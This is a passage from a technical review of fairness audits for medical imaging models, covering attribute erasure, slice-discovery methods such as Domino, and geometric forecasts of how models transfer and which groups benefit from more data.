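| Under 40 | 0.167 → 0.054 | 0.136 → 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 → 0.035 | 0.069 → 0.051 |
| Black patients | 0.095 → 0.044 | 0.106 → 0.096 |

Erasure greatly reduced the gap for patients under 40 on BiomedCLIP, but cut it by only a quarter on RAD-DINO. Overall AUROC fell by only about 0.02 and 0.01, respectively. The change for Black patients on BiomedCLIP is less certain, because its confidence interval includes zero.

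The erasure was far from complete. A nonlinear probe could still predict sex from RAD-DINO's edited representations with an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.998 before. It predicted age with an AUROC of 0.692 from RAD-DINO's edited representations and 0.561 from BiomedCLIP's. The age gap shrank more on BiomedCLIP, where less age information survived. We would expect this if age information caused the gap, but two encoders are too few to establish a pattern.

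These figures have three limitations. Askari and Golnari ran each experiment with only three random seeds, too few for reliable confidence intervals, though the gap for patients under 40 on BiomedCLIP fell every time. They also fitted LEACE on all patients, including those in the test set. LEACE equalises the group averages in the data it is fitted to, so it may work less well on new patients. Finally, they report no comparison with shuffled attribute labels, which would show how much of the change comes from editing the representations at all, rather than from removing group information.

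Erasure didn't help everyone, either. On BiomedCLIP, pulling the groups' scores together moved the underdiagnosis rate (how often the network missed disease) for patients aged 80 and over from 2.7 points below the reference group's to 3.5 points above it.

Kim and colleagues got a different result with linear classifiers and X-rays from Boston. When they removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age together, the classifiers' AUROC fell by 0.026, but the gaps between sexes and between age groups changed by only 0.0003 on average. Removing race barely changed the racial gap, and removing the two heart conditions widened it from 0.071 to 0.079.

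The two results are compatible because Askari and Golnari compared error rates at a cut-off, while Kim's team compared AUROCs. With a linear classifier, erasure mainly removes a shift in a whole group's scores, so it is better suited to reducing gaps in error rates at a cut-off than gaps in AUROC.

### What determines the cost

Kim's team also asked why removing some attributes reduces performance more than removing others. They measured the drop for all 1,440 combinations of 24 attributes, ten findings and six models. For each attribute and finding, they calculated an odds ratio, which compares the odds of the finding in patients with and without the attribute. The strength of this association explained 51% of the variation in the drop. Among the yes-or-no attributes, accounting for how well a probe could decode the attribute added less than one percentage point.

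The order of the attributes was nearly the same for all six models, although the models differed in design and training data. The rank correlation between any two models' orderings was at least 0.97. The order apparently depends mostly on which attributes accompany which diseases in the hospital's data. This makes sense because the auditor trains a new classifier on those data, and the classifier learns whatever associations they contain.

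Sharma's results fit this explanation. On PAPILA, DINOv2 encoded about half as much age information as RETFound but had a higher erasure cost (0.090 against 0.057). On ODIR-5K, where age and glaucoma are only weakly associated, DINOv2 had the lowest erasure cost of the three models.

The odds ratios are useful for deciding which attributes to test first, but they can't distinguish a shortcut from an overlap between conditions. For example, heart failure often causes fluid in the lungs, so removing information about one can remove real signs of the other.

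### A retrained classifier is not the deployed model

In Sharma's main test and the audits by Askari and Golnari and by Kim's team, the researchers froze a network, trained a new classifier on its representations, and trained another after erasing group information from them. The results are therefore limited to those new classifiers, which may differ from the one a hospital uses.

Sometimes the difference is small. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined a chest X-ray model that outsiders can use only through an interface that returns its representations. They can't adjust the network, so every disease detector they build on it is a classifier on frozen representations. Even then, the auditor should test the classifier that the hospital uses.

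The result of an erasure test can depend on whether the classifier is retrained. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and measured how well a classifier identified each person's profession. With the classifier's weights fixed, the gap between women and men in true-positive rates, summarised across professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158, apparently because other information in the representations reproduced much of the same bias. Keeping the weights fixed tests whether the original classifier uses the erased directions, while refitting tests whether a new one could do without them.

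Many developers also fine-tune the network itself, which changes the representations. Sharma fine-tuned the last four of RETFound's 24 blocks on PAPILA, using three random seeds. The AUROC for glaucoma stayed about the same (0.826 before and 0.827 to 0.837 after), but the correlation between glaucoma scores and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. An audit of the frozen network would have substantially underestimated how much the fine-tuned one depended on age. On the larger ODIR-5K dataset, the correlation rose only from 0.11 to 0.15, and AUROC improved to about 0.91.

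Retraining the entire network can reduce both group information and unfairness, but it doesn't show that the first reduction caused the second. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) trained chest X-ray networks on randomly rotated, stretched, shrunk and warped images. Demographics became harder to predict from the representations, and differences in error rates shrank by 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. The distortions changed everything the networks learned, so the smaller gaps could have come from better disease features, weaker demographic ones, or both.

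The more direct approach is to erase information inside the deployed model and run its later layers on the result, as Elazar and colleagues did. When Belrose's team repeated that experiment on BERT, erasing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11, although probes decode it best at earlier layers. An auditor who tested only the layer with the highest probe score would have missed the largest effect.

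Auditors can also insert information rather than remove it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes activation patching, in which a researcher takes part of the model's representation of an input that has a property and copies it into the model's processing of an input that lacks it. If the output shifts towards the one the model gives for the first input, the model uses the copied information. Steering, which Fuentes and Mueller used, works similarly.

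An auditor can run the equivalent test on a disease detector by erasing age from the penultimate layer, leaving the prediction layer's weights and the cut-off unchanged, and comparing each age group's miss rate before and after. The auditor should repeat the test with shuffled ages, because weights trained on the original vectors may perform worse on any edited vectors, even if the edit doesn't remove age.

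## Finding failing groups that nobody has labelled

The tests described so far require a label for each patient's group, but these labels may be missing or too broad. For example, "collapsed lung" covers both patients who already have a chest tube and patients who still need one. As described earlier, X-ray models can rely on the tube to detect the condition. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) warns that the resulting errors on patients without a tube could be life-threatening.

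A model can do well on a category as a whole but badly on an unlabelled part of it, a problem that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named hidden stratification in 2019. Slice discovery is the search for such parts, on the assumption that similar patients have similar vectors.

### From clusters to a confirmed failure

For data with named columns, such as age and postcode, software can search combinations of columns directly. Slice Finder, which *CASPER* (2026) describes, does this with decision trees or with a wider search that tests each candidate for statistical significance. Images have no such columns, so most methods for images follow these steps:

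1. Run the model on labelled validation data and record each case's vector, true label and prediction. The vector can come from the audited model or from another network.
2. Cluster the cases so that members of a cluster have similar vectors and, in many methods, similar errors.
3. Rank the clusters. Some methods multiply a cluster's error rate by its number of errors, which keeps tiny clusters from coming first.
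4. Describe the worst clusters in words. This step is often the hardest, and *GH-ESD* (2025) criticises most methods for returning regions of vector space rather than concepts that people understand.
5. Collect new cases that fit the cluster and check that the model still does badly on them.

Suppose the validation set contains 1,500 ill patients and the model misses 20% of them. Clustering divides them into 15 groups of 100, and in the worst group the model misses 30. If every patient had the same 20% chance of being missed, a group chosen in advance would have 30 or more misses about 1.1% of the time. But the auditor picked this group because it was the worst of 15, and the chance that at least one of 15 groups would have that many misses is 1 − 0.989¹⁵, or about 15%.

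The auditor therefore sorts new patients into the same clusters. Suppose 200 ill patients fall into the suspect cluster and the model misses 56 of them, or 28%. Chance alone would produce that many misses in fewer than one sample in 100. The auditor doesn't need to correct for multiple tests this time, because only one cluster is being tested.

The correction for 15 groups works only if the clustering ignored the model's errors. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give the example of a model that is 90% accurate on pictures of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors could return only the 10% that the model got wrong, and the auditor would conclude that the model always fails on such pictures. New data solve this problem only if the auditor assigns new cases to the cluster without using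 the model's predictions. Otherwise the method can select the errors again.

### How GEORGE, Spotlight and Domino form clusters

Three early methods for images differ mainly in how much the clustering step knows about errors.

| Method | Vectors it clusters | How it forms groups |
|---|---|---|
| GEORGE (2020) | The audited model's, reduced to a few numbers | Groups similar cases within each true label, ignoring errors |
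| Spotlight (2021) | The audited model's | Looks for dense regions where the model's errors are large |
| Domino (2022) | Those of CLIP, a network that gives images and their captions similar vectors | Groups cases with similar vectors, true labels and predictions |

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, a method based on the observation that unlabelled subclasses often form separate clusters inside a network. GEORGE uses these clusters as approximate labels and trains a new model to do well on the cluster where it performs worst. This raised accuracy on the worst subclass by up to 22 percentage points.

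Domino assumes that each case belongs to one of several slices. It calculates how well a case matches a slice as follows:

match = size of the slice × fit of the vector × (share with the same true label)^γ × (share with the same prediction)^γ

The method starts from a guess at the slices, assigns cases to the slices they match, updates each slice's centre, spread and shares, and repeats. The number γ sets how much errors count. Suppose the model called an ill patient healthy, and the patient otherwise fits two slices equally well. The model called 80% of the first slice healthy and 20% of the second. If γ is 1, the patient matches the first slice four times as well as the second. If γ is 10, the patient matches it 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as well. A low γ therefore gives clusters of similar cases that may have ordinary error rates, while a very high γ just collects the model's mistakes.

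Domino describes a slice by averaging the slice's vectors and subtracting the average vector for its most common class. It then picks the phrase whose CLIP vector best matches the result.

### Tests with planted failures

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 trials with known failing slices in photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. They created the failures by making a subclass rare, correlating the label with another feature, or corrupting some labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked phrase named the slice correctly in 35% to 41% of trials, depending on the type of failure.

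On photographs, the audited model's own vectors did worse than those of two outside networks. Among the ten images that best fitted a slice, the share that truly belonged to it was nearly 15 percentage points lower. The gap was much smaller when the model had learned to rely on a feature tied to the label. This makes sense because a model has to represent such a feature to use it, but may discard whatever distinguishes a rare subclass. An auditor looking for both kinds of failure should cluster the model's own vectors and also those of an outside network.

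Plumb and colleagues wanted to know every failing group in advance, so they trained networks to detect whether artificial pictures of coloured shapes contained a square. They gave wrong training labels to one, two or three kinds of picture, and the networks learned to fail on exactly those. A method counted as finding a group if at least 80% of the pictures in each relevant cluster belonged to the group and those clusters together contained at least 80% of the group's pictures. In a second experiment with ordinary photographs, the researchers lowered both thresholds to 50%.

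| Method | Groups found, artificial pictures | False discoveries, artificial pictures | Groups found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, reduces each of the audited model's vectors to two numbers and adds the model's confidence before clustering. It still missed half of the planted groups in photographs, even with easier thresholds. The false-discovery rate for photographs is unknown because a network trained on real images may have failures that nobody planted.

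All the methods found a smaller share of the failing groups when a model had more of them, often because they merged several groups into one cluster. All except Spotlight also did worse on narrowly defined groups. This matters for fairness audits because a real model may fail on several small groups at once.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) later confirmed that performance depends heavily on the data. It compared several methods on four image datasets with known failing groups, using five random seeds. For ordinary networks, 44% to 75% of the ten most typical images in Domino's best-matching slices came from the right group. For Spotlight, which had done well on the artificial pictures, the figure was 0% to 25%.

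A slice can score well on its top ten images and still be poor overall. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds shown against land or water, 53% of Domino's top ten images came from the right group, but only 5% of the whole slice did. Someone who looked at the top ten might guess the problem correctly, but the slice's error rate would be based mostly on images from other groups.

Konforti and colleagues' own method scored 78% to 100% on the top-ten measure. It can show which concept the network got wrong, but it works only on networks that first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then predict the label from them. On Waterbirds, the network classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the watery background, the usual explanation for errors on land birds, does not fully account for them. In one failing slice, the network had also mistaken the birds for medium-sized ones,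 and 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were waterbirds.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion

A slice helps an auditor only if someone can say what its members have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to do this for a network that detects objects in photographs. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 images, chosen by Domino, by PlaneSpot or at random from the network's errors. For each set, the student described a group on which the network did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza".

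The researchers then looked for new images that fitted each description, and found enough to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of the same object in general.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

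Only Domino did significantly better than random errors. The two methods also ranked in the opposite order in the planted tests, which suggests that a method's success at recovering planted groups is a poor guide to how well it helps people.

Slices that looked convincing were no more reliable. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all slices from the two methods. A slice can look convincing without revealing a weakness because a method that selects errors can return 20 pictures of broccoli on pizza that the network got wrong and omit all those it got right. The three students who saw the same slice agreed on its meaning in only a quarter of cases, and in 30% all three gave different answers. Before acting on a slice, an auditor should write down its description and test it on images someone chose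 without knowing the network's answers.

### Clusters in medical images

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied a simplified Domino to chest X-rays and skin lesions. They removed the true labels from its formula so that it could sort patients without a diagnosis. They fitted 15 clusters on validation images and used them to sort separate test images.

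In a test where the correct answer was known, they added bright lines and a hospital tag to X-rays, each more often when the patient had an enlarged heart. They treated the lines as a recorded attribute and the tag as a hidden one. Comparing accuracy on X-rays with and without the lines missed the much larger differences that the tag caused, but the clusters revealed them.

On unaltered X-rays, the detector was about 90% accurate in most clusters, but the method found some in which it was less than 60% accurate. Accuracy was never that low in groups based on 20 recorded attributes, including age and sex. However, the comparison favours the clusters, because the researchers averaged each patient's result over all the recorded attributes, which evens out differences between groups, but averaged the cluster results only over random seeds.

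The clustering also used the model's predictions, which could explain the most striking result, a cluster of 738 skin lesions on which the model was only 5% accurate. Only 17 of the lesions were malignant, so nearly all the errors must have been false alarms. When cancer is rare, any cluster of lesions that the model mostly classifies as malignant will have low accuracy, whatever the lesions look like. Peer reviewers asked for cluster sizes and significance tests, but Bissoto and colleagues left the tests to later work.

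The clusters did not correspond to demographic groups. On X-rays, they mixed patients of different sexes, ages and ethnicities. On skin images, they followed the size and colour of the lesion.

Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, used clusters to train fairer models on two collections of skin images and one of mammograms. Their method clusters the images by vector alone and chooses the number of clusters with a formula that rewards a close fit and penalises extra clusters. It then treats the clusters as the groups on which the model should perform equally well. For the 9,948 skin images in HAM10000, it chose seven clusters.

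The table shows how an ordinary network did on the test images in each cluster. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The last column gives *p*(1 − *p*), the score from predicting the cluster's cancer rate *p* for every image in it.

| Malignant | Over 60 | Men | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score from cancer rate alone |
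|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21% | 49% | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3% | 26% | 46% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 14% | 44% | 59% | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 19% | 30% | 39% | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 27% | 45% | 45% | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 36% | 65% | 64% | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 66% | 76% | 70% | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The last two columns are almost the same, so the Brier scores mostly reflect how common cancer is in each cluster. Masroor and colleagues instead take the higher scores as a sign that the network is less reliable on severe cases. The AUROCs, which don't depend on prevalence, range from 0.61 to 0.82, but the published percentages imply that the cluster with the highest AUROC contains only seven cancers. By the FRAME audit's formula, the 0.21 difference has a standard error of about 0.12, so it could be due to chance.

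The researchers describe the match between clusters and demographic groups as weak. No cluster consists of a single group, but the share of patients over 60 ranges from 21% to 76% across clusters and tends to rise with the cancer rate. The clusters therefore separate patients partly by age, probably because cancer is more common in older patients.

Training with the clusters helped demographic groups somewhat. Averaged over the three datasets, the best method's AUROC gap between recorded groups was 0.067 with clusters and 0.082 with the recorded groups. Clusters gave a smaller gap for five of the six fairness methods tested and a larger one for the sixth. The clusters depend on the network that supplies the vectors. The same selection formula chose five clusters for DINOv2 and ten for CLIP, and the researchers say the clustering needs to become more stable.

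### Spectral clustering of chest X-rays

*Uncovering Latent Subgroups* (Rahman and Ogbuokiri, 2026) applies spectral clustering to CLIP's vectors for CheXpert X-rays. This method makes no assumption about the shape of a cluster. It links images with similar vectors, then divides them into groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups.

Suppose links of strength 1 join image 1 to image 2 and image 3 to image 4, and a link of strength 0.1 joins image 2 to image 3. The simplest version of the method puts these links in a matrix. Each diagonal entry is the total strength of one image's links, and every other entry is minus the strength of the link between two images. The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0, 0.10, 2.00 and 2.10. The number of eigenvalues close to zero is the number of nearly separate groups, so the large jump after the second eigenvalue, called the eigengap,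 indicates two clusters.

Rahman and Ogbuokiri found stable clusters on which the model's performance differed, and they conclude that comparisons of demographic groups miss these differences. Their clustering doesn't use the model's errors, so a gap between clusters can't arise merely from grouping its mistakes together. But we can't tell from a cluster's stability what the cluster represents. X-rays taken from the front and from the side would also form stable clusters, and a performance gap between them would not in itself be unfair to anyone.

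### Combining demographic groups with image conditions

Clusters that follow blur or lighting can still matter for fairness if poor image quality harms some people more than others. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, tested whether it does, without using representations. They trained two networks to classify faces as male or female on three public datasets, and divided the test images by combinations of race, age, lighting, image quality and accessories such as glasses. Where a dataset had no labels for lighting or quality, they measured brightness and sharpness and split each into low, medium and high.

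The largest gap was on the UTKFace dataset, where one network was 92.3% accurate overall, 86.6% accurate in the worst category of lighting or quality, and 65.9% accurate in the worst combination of attributes. The gaps on FairFace were about 21 points for both networks, and the gaps on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, were about 8 points.

The worst groups were small. An accuracy of 65.91% is consistent with 29 correct answers out of 44, or 15 errors. At the network's overall error rate, 44 images would produce three or four errors on average, so chance is an unlikely explanation even after a search of many groups. The true gap is probably smaller than 26 points, though, because the worst of many small groups usually scores low partly by chance.

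Small groups make repairs especially hard to judge. A training method that concentrates on the worst group cut the accuracy gap on UTKFace from 26.4 to 16.7 points. A fall in overall accuracy accounts for 2.9 points of that reduction, and the other 6.8 points amount to three more correct answers in a group of 44. The researchers trained each model only once.

This approach produces groups that anyone can understand, and every group is partly demographic by design. But it finds only combinations of attributes that somebody thought to record or measure.

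### Groups that clustering cannot find

Clustering tends to separate images by their largest differences, but group information can lie in much smaller ones, as the earlier PCA plots showed. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports the same pattern in models similar to CLIP. Unlike a probe, a clustering method has no group labels to learn from, so it may sort the X-rays by contrast or patient position and leave each cluster with a similar mix of races.

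A failing group can go unnoticed when its members share a cluster with people from other groups. Masroor and colleagues prove that if each demographic group is made up of whole clusters, no group can have a higher average loss (the error measure used in training) than the worst cluster. In their skin images, every cluster whose sex mix is recorded contains both men and women, so the guarantee doesn't apply. For example, a cluster of 60 men and 40 women with a 20% error rate could have no errors among the men and a 50% error rate among the women.

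Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino can give a false sense of security for this reason, and they recommend using it alongside ordinary tests on representative, accurately labelled data. An auditor without group labels can still ask a random sample of patients which groups they belong to. The sample should come from all the clusters, including those where the model seems to do well.

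## Predicting failures before deployment

Slice discovery requires labelled cases, which a hospital may not have when it decides whether to buy a detector. The hospital then needs a forecast of the detector's failures based on the developer's data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting such failures a significant challenge for current interpretability methods. Researchers have nevertheless checked some forecasts against later results, including forecasts of how well a model performs on new kinds of data and which groups need more training data.

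### The shape of a class

In an image classifier, each picture of a dog produces one vector in the penultimate layer, and the vectors for all the dog pictures form a cloud of points. Chou and colleagues measure the shape of these clouds, starting with how easily a linear classifier can separate the clouds of different classes. Separation is usually possible when each vector has hundreds of dimensions, so they make the task harder by projecting the vectors at random onto fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is the smallest number of dimensions at which the clouds stay separable in at least half of the random projections. A low value means the classes are easy to tell apart.

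The critical dimension depends on three properties of the clouds. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which images of the same class differ from one another. Effective radius is the size of those differences relative to the class's average vector. Effective utility, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how efficiently the network's compression of each class helps to separate it from the others. It falls towards 0 if the network squeezes a class into a single point. All three give the most weight to the images that matter most for the boundary between classes. The formula is:

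critical dimension = (number of classes × effective dimension) / [effective utility × (1 + 1 / effective radius²)]

With two classes, an effective dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, the critical dimension is 20 / (0.9 × 2), or about 11. Halving the effective dimension to 5 halves the critical dimension to about 5.6, so the network can separate these two classes more easily.

### Forecasting transfer to new classes

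To find out what these properties predict, Chou's team trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. For each network design, they combined four learning rates, four settings of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random seeds, and used two training algorithms. Every network had a training accuracy above 99% and a test accuracy between 88% and 95%. The team then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its representations of CIFAR-100, which contains 100 other kinds of object. They tried to predict this classifier's accuracy using only measurements, or markers, from CIFAR-10.

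The table shows how strongly two markers correlated with accuracy on the new classes, as Chou and colleagues report on a conference poster. Each row covers at most 48 networks.

| Network design | Effective dimension | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| VGG | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| MobileNet | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

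Networks with a higher effective dimension did better on new classes, although a lower one makes familiar classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues suggest that networks with a low dimension have specialised too much. A network can tell ten classes apart using a few features, such as the grass behind a cow, that may be little use for anything else. This remains a hypothesis, because the team did not check which features the networks had dropped. The rule also applies only to networks that already do well on familiar data, since untrained networks have a very high effective dimension but transfer poorly.

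The researchers compared 18 markers, and some simpler ones also predicted transfer well. One is the participation ratio, which counts the directions in which a class varies substantially:

participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² / sum of the squared variances

The variances are measured along the class's principal components. If they are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36 / 18 = 2, because one direction has most of the variance. An auditor can compute the ratio from the covariance matrix alone.

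### A test on released networks

Picking the best of 18 markers after seeing the results would exaggerate how well it works. Chou's team therefore tested the two markers that had done well on CIFAR-10, effective dimension and effective utility, on the 20 pairs of released networks mentioned earlier, in which the second set of weights is always more accurate on ImageNet. The team predicted that one set would transfer better only if it scored higher on both markers by more than the combined standard errors. They then trained linear classifiers on nine other datasets, including images of flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

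For one design, RegNet_X 1.6GF, the first set of weights had an effective dimension of 11.35 and the second 9.19. The first was less accurate on ImageNet (77.0% against 79.7%) but much more accurate on cars (54.0% against 40.5%) and aircraft (40.4% against 23.0%), as the markers predicted. Overall, the forecasts were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, a figure that appears to cover all 20 designs.

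A rule that needs no markers is a fairer baseline. The 126 comparisons cover 14 designs, and the markers favoured the first set of weights in 13 of them. The published accuracies are enough to score the other rules on the same comparisons.

| Rule | Correct out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Choose the set with higher effective dimension and utility | 92 (73%) |
| Always choose the first set | 85 (67%) |
| Choose the set with higher ImageNet accuracy (always the second) | 40 (32%) |

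Choosing by the markers was right in seven more comparisons than always choosing the first set. That advantage comes entirely from one design, a Wide ResNet, for which the markers correctly pointed to the second set. They wrongly pointed to the first set for two large vision transformers, where the second set also did better on most datasets. The test is therefore good evidence that ImageNet accuracy can be a poor guide to transfer, but weak evidence that the markers can identify which designs are exceptions. It does not single out effective dimension and utility either, since other markers and pairs of markers scored between 62% and 76%.

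The forecast also matters less if a developer retrains the whole network. When the team did this on flowers and cars, both sets of weights reached similar accuracy, although the first set sometimes learned faster.

### When the labels stay the same

These results all concern new classes of object. Chou and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on blurred, darkened or otherwise corrupted images of the same ten classes. Ordinary test accuracy best predicted performance on these images, though imperfectly, and the link with effective dimension did not hold. A disease detector that moves to another hospital usually has to recognise the same diseases in images that look different, which is closer to this experiment than to the tests on new classes.

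In *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) report that other geometric markers do predict accuracy when the classes stay the same. They saved copies of a ResNet-18 at intervals during training on CIFAR-10 and linked each image's vector to its nearest neighbours in the same class. A measure of how tangled these links were had a rank correlation of −0.88 with accuracy on shifted data. But the average length of the vectors, which is much easier to compute, had a correlation of −0.91.

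Comparing copies from a single training run is also an easy test. Accuracy tends to rise during training, so any quantity that changes steadily over the same period will correlate with it. Choosing by the tangledness measure gave the best copy, with an accuracy of 89.75%, but that was the last one saved, which a developer would probably have used anyway. Choosing by a second marker gave a copy with an accuracy of only 71.25%. Hazratian and Zia's comparison also leaves out ordinary test accuracy, the strongest predictor in Chou's experiment on corrupted images. They recommend their combined score only for ranking copies within one run.

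Neither team measured a gap between demographic groups. Chou's forecasts on the HAM10000 skin images came closest, but they were forecasts of accuracy across all patients. They were right for 11 of 14 designs, while always choosing the first set would have been right for 12. A forecast of overall accuracy can't replace a forecast of fairness, because in Yang's experiments accuracy carried over to new hospitals much more reliably than fairness did. An auditor could measure each group's point clouds separately and test whether their shape predicts which group will lose the most accuracy, but these experiments don't show whether that would work.

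### Which groups need more training data

A developer who finds that a model does worse for one group often collects more data from that group. This can be expensive, and it doesn't always help. Alloula and colleagues looked for a way to predict when it will. They trained a network on a random sample of a dataset, then trained it further on 11 datasets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They measured how much the network's performance on that group improved.

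Neither a group's rarity in the original training data nor the model's poor accuracy on it reliably predicted how much extra data would help, although developers often assume that extra data helps most in these cases. The effect of extra data correlated strongly with the model's initial accuracy on a group in a dataset of online comments (0.93), but the correlation was only 0.06 in skin images. A group's rarity did not correlate significantly with the effect in any of the three real datasets.

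The researchers instead propose the latent separation hypothesis, which holds that a group's share of the training data matters more when the model's representations separate that group from others with the same true label. If ill men and ill women have nearly the same representations, a classifier that learns to recognise illness in men will also recognise it in women.

They illustrate this with a small network trained to sort red and green handwritten digits into odd and even. The task doesn't require the network to represent colour, but it does require some information about which digit is shown. Digits above and below five were about twice as far apart in the network's representations as red and green digits were. As the hypothesis predicts, accuracy on high or low digits dropped sharply when they were scarce in the later training data, while accuracy on red or green digits hardly changed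 when those were scarce.

### A limit on how much a group's accuracy can change

Alloula and colleagues prove one part of the hypothesis. They compare two classifiers that use the same frozen representations but learn from data with different shares of each group. They measure separation by total variation, computed separately for ill and healthy patients. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose the separation is at most ε among ill patients and at most ε among healthy ones. Any classifier's detection rate for ill patients in one group is then within ε of its rate for all ill patients.
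2. This is true of both classifiers. If the detection rate for all ill patients differs between them by some amount, the rate for one group can differ by at most that amount plus 2ε.
3. The same holds for healthy patients. Averaging the two rates gives balanced accuracy, so:

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2 × separation + change in overall accuracy

If the separation is 0.05 and overall accuracy changes by 0.01, a group's accuracy can change by at most 2 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.11. A group with an accuracy of 0.80 would therefore stay between 0.69 and 0.91, whatever its share of the training data.

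The proof also implies a tighter limit for large groups, because they make up most of the population and so can't differ much from it. The guarantee is weakest for minorities, who are usually the reason for the audit. If one group supplies 80% of both the ill and the healthy patients, the limit in this example falls to 0.03 for that group and 0.09 for the other.

The theorem guarantees that a group's share matters little when separation is low, but not that it matters a lot when separation is high. Like the earlier limit on error rates, the guarantee requires total variation for the whole vector, not the researchers' average over single numbers. If the value of at least 0.76 between men and women in Glocker's chest X-ray detector also held among patients with the same diagnosis, the limit would exceed 1 and rule nothing out. The averaged measure may still be a useful predictor, but only experiments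 can establish that.

### How well separation predicted the effect

Besides using the coloured digits, the team had networks detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, malignant lesions in skin images from HAM10000, and toxic comments in the Civil Comments dataset of online comments. The table shows how many percentage points a group's balanced accuracy gained, on average, as its share rose from 0% to 100% and the whole network continued to train. The comment groups depend on whether a comment mentions gender, race or sexual orientation, not on who wrote it.

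| Attribute | Chest X-rays | Skin images | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute with the largest effect | 3.4 (front or side view) | 12.9 (source of the image) | 9.4 (sexual orientation) |
| Sex or gender | 0.4 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| Race | −0.3 | Not tested | 3.7 |
| Random split | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.8 |

Random groups should show no effect, so their results of up to one point in either direction suggest how much noise to expect. The effects of sex and race in chest X-rays are within that range. The effect of sex in skin images is well outside it, so the chest X-ray results are no reason to ignore demographic balance elsewhere. Retraining only the last layer produced smaller effects, the largest being two points.

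Groups that were further apart in the representations generally gained more from extra data. When the team trained whole networks, from scratch or from the earlier version, the correlation between separation and the effect on the model's loss ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, depending on the dataset and the distance measure. Each correlation uses only about ten attributes for the chest X-rays and five or six for the other datasets. With five attributes, even a correlation of 0.85 would not be significant at the usual 5% level. The stronger evidence is that the relationship was positive across datasets, training methods and distance measures.

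The researchers then tested the method when a developer would be most likely to use it, before any further training. They measured separation in two large chest X-ray models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2. Imaging attributes, such as the view and whether the scanner was portable, separated the X-rays most, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. The researchers therefore predicted that balancing the training data by imaging attributes would help most.

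The separation between groups in a model's representations correlated with the effect of a group's share of the training data, with correlations from 0.60 to 0.95. Balancing the data by view or type of scanner raised average group accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race made little difference. In at least one of these experiments, though, the three-point gain was measured against training data that excluded one group entirely. Developers whose data already include some of each group should expect a smaller gain, because accuracy changed about twice as fast with a group's share when one group supplied less than a tenth of the data.

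### Reducing the separation on purpose

Separation and sensitivity could be correlated because both depend on something else, such as how different two kinds of image look. To test for a causal link, Alloula and colleagues trained a chest X-ray network with a penalty on the distance between the average representations of front and side views with the same diagnosis. They then measured the effect on five attributes that had shown high separation.

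| | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average separation | 0.995 | 0.87 |
| Change in a group's accuracy with its share of the data | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.794 | 0.737 |

The sensitivity disappeared, as the hypothesis predicts, but the theorem can't explain why, because a separation of 0.87 still puts the limit on changes in accuracy well above 1. The penalty also lowered overall accuracy by nearly six points to remove an effect of one point. It may have made the network worse at using many kinds of information, including whatever had made a group's share matter. The researchers call this evidence preliminary and did not intend the penalty as a repair.

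### What could make the forecast wrong

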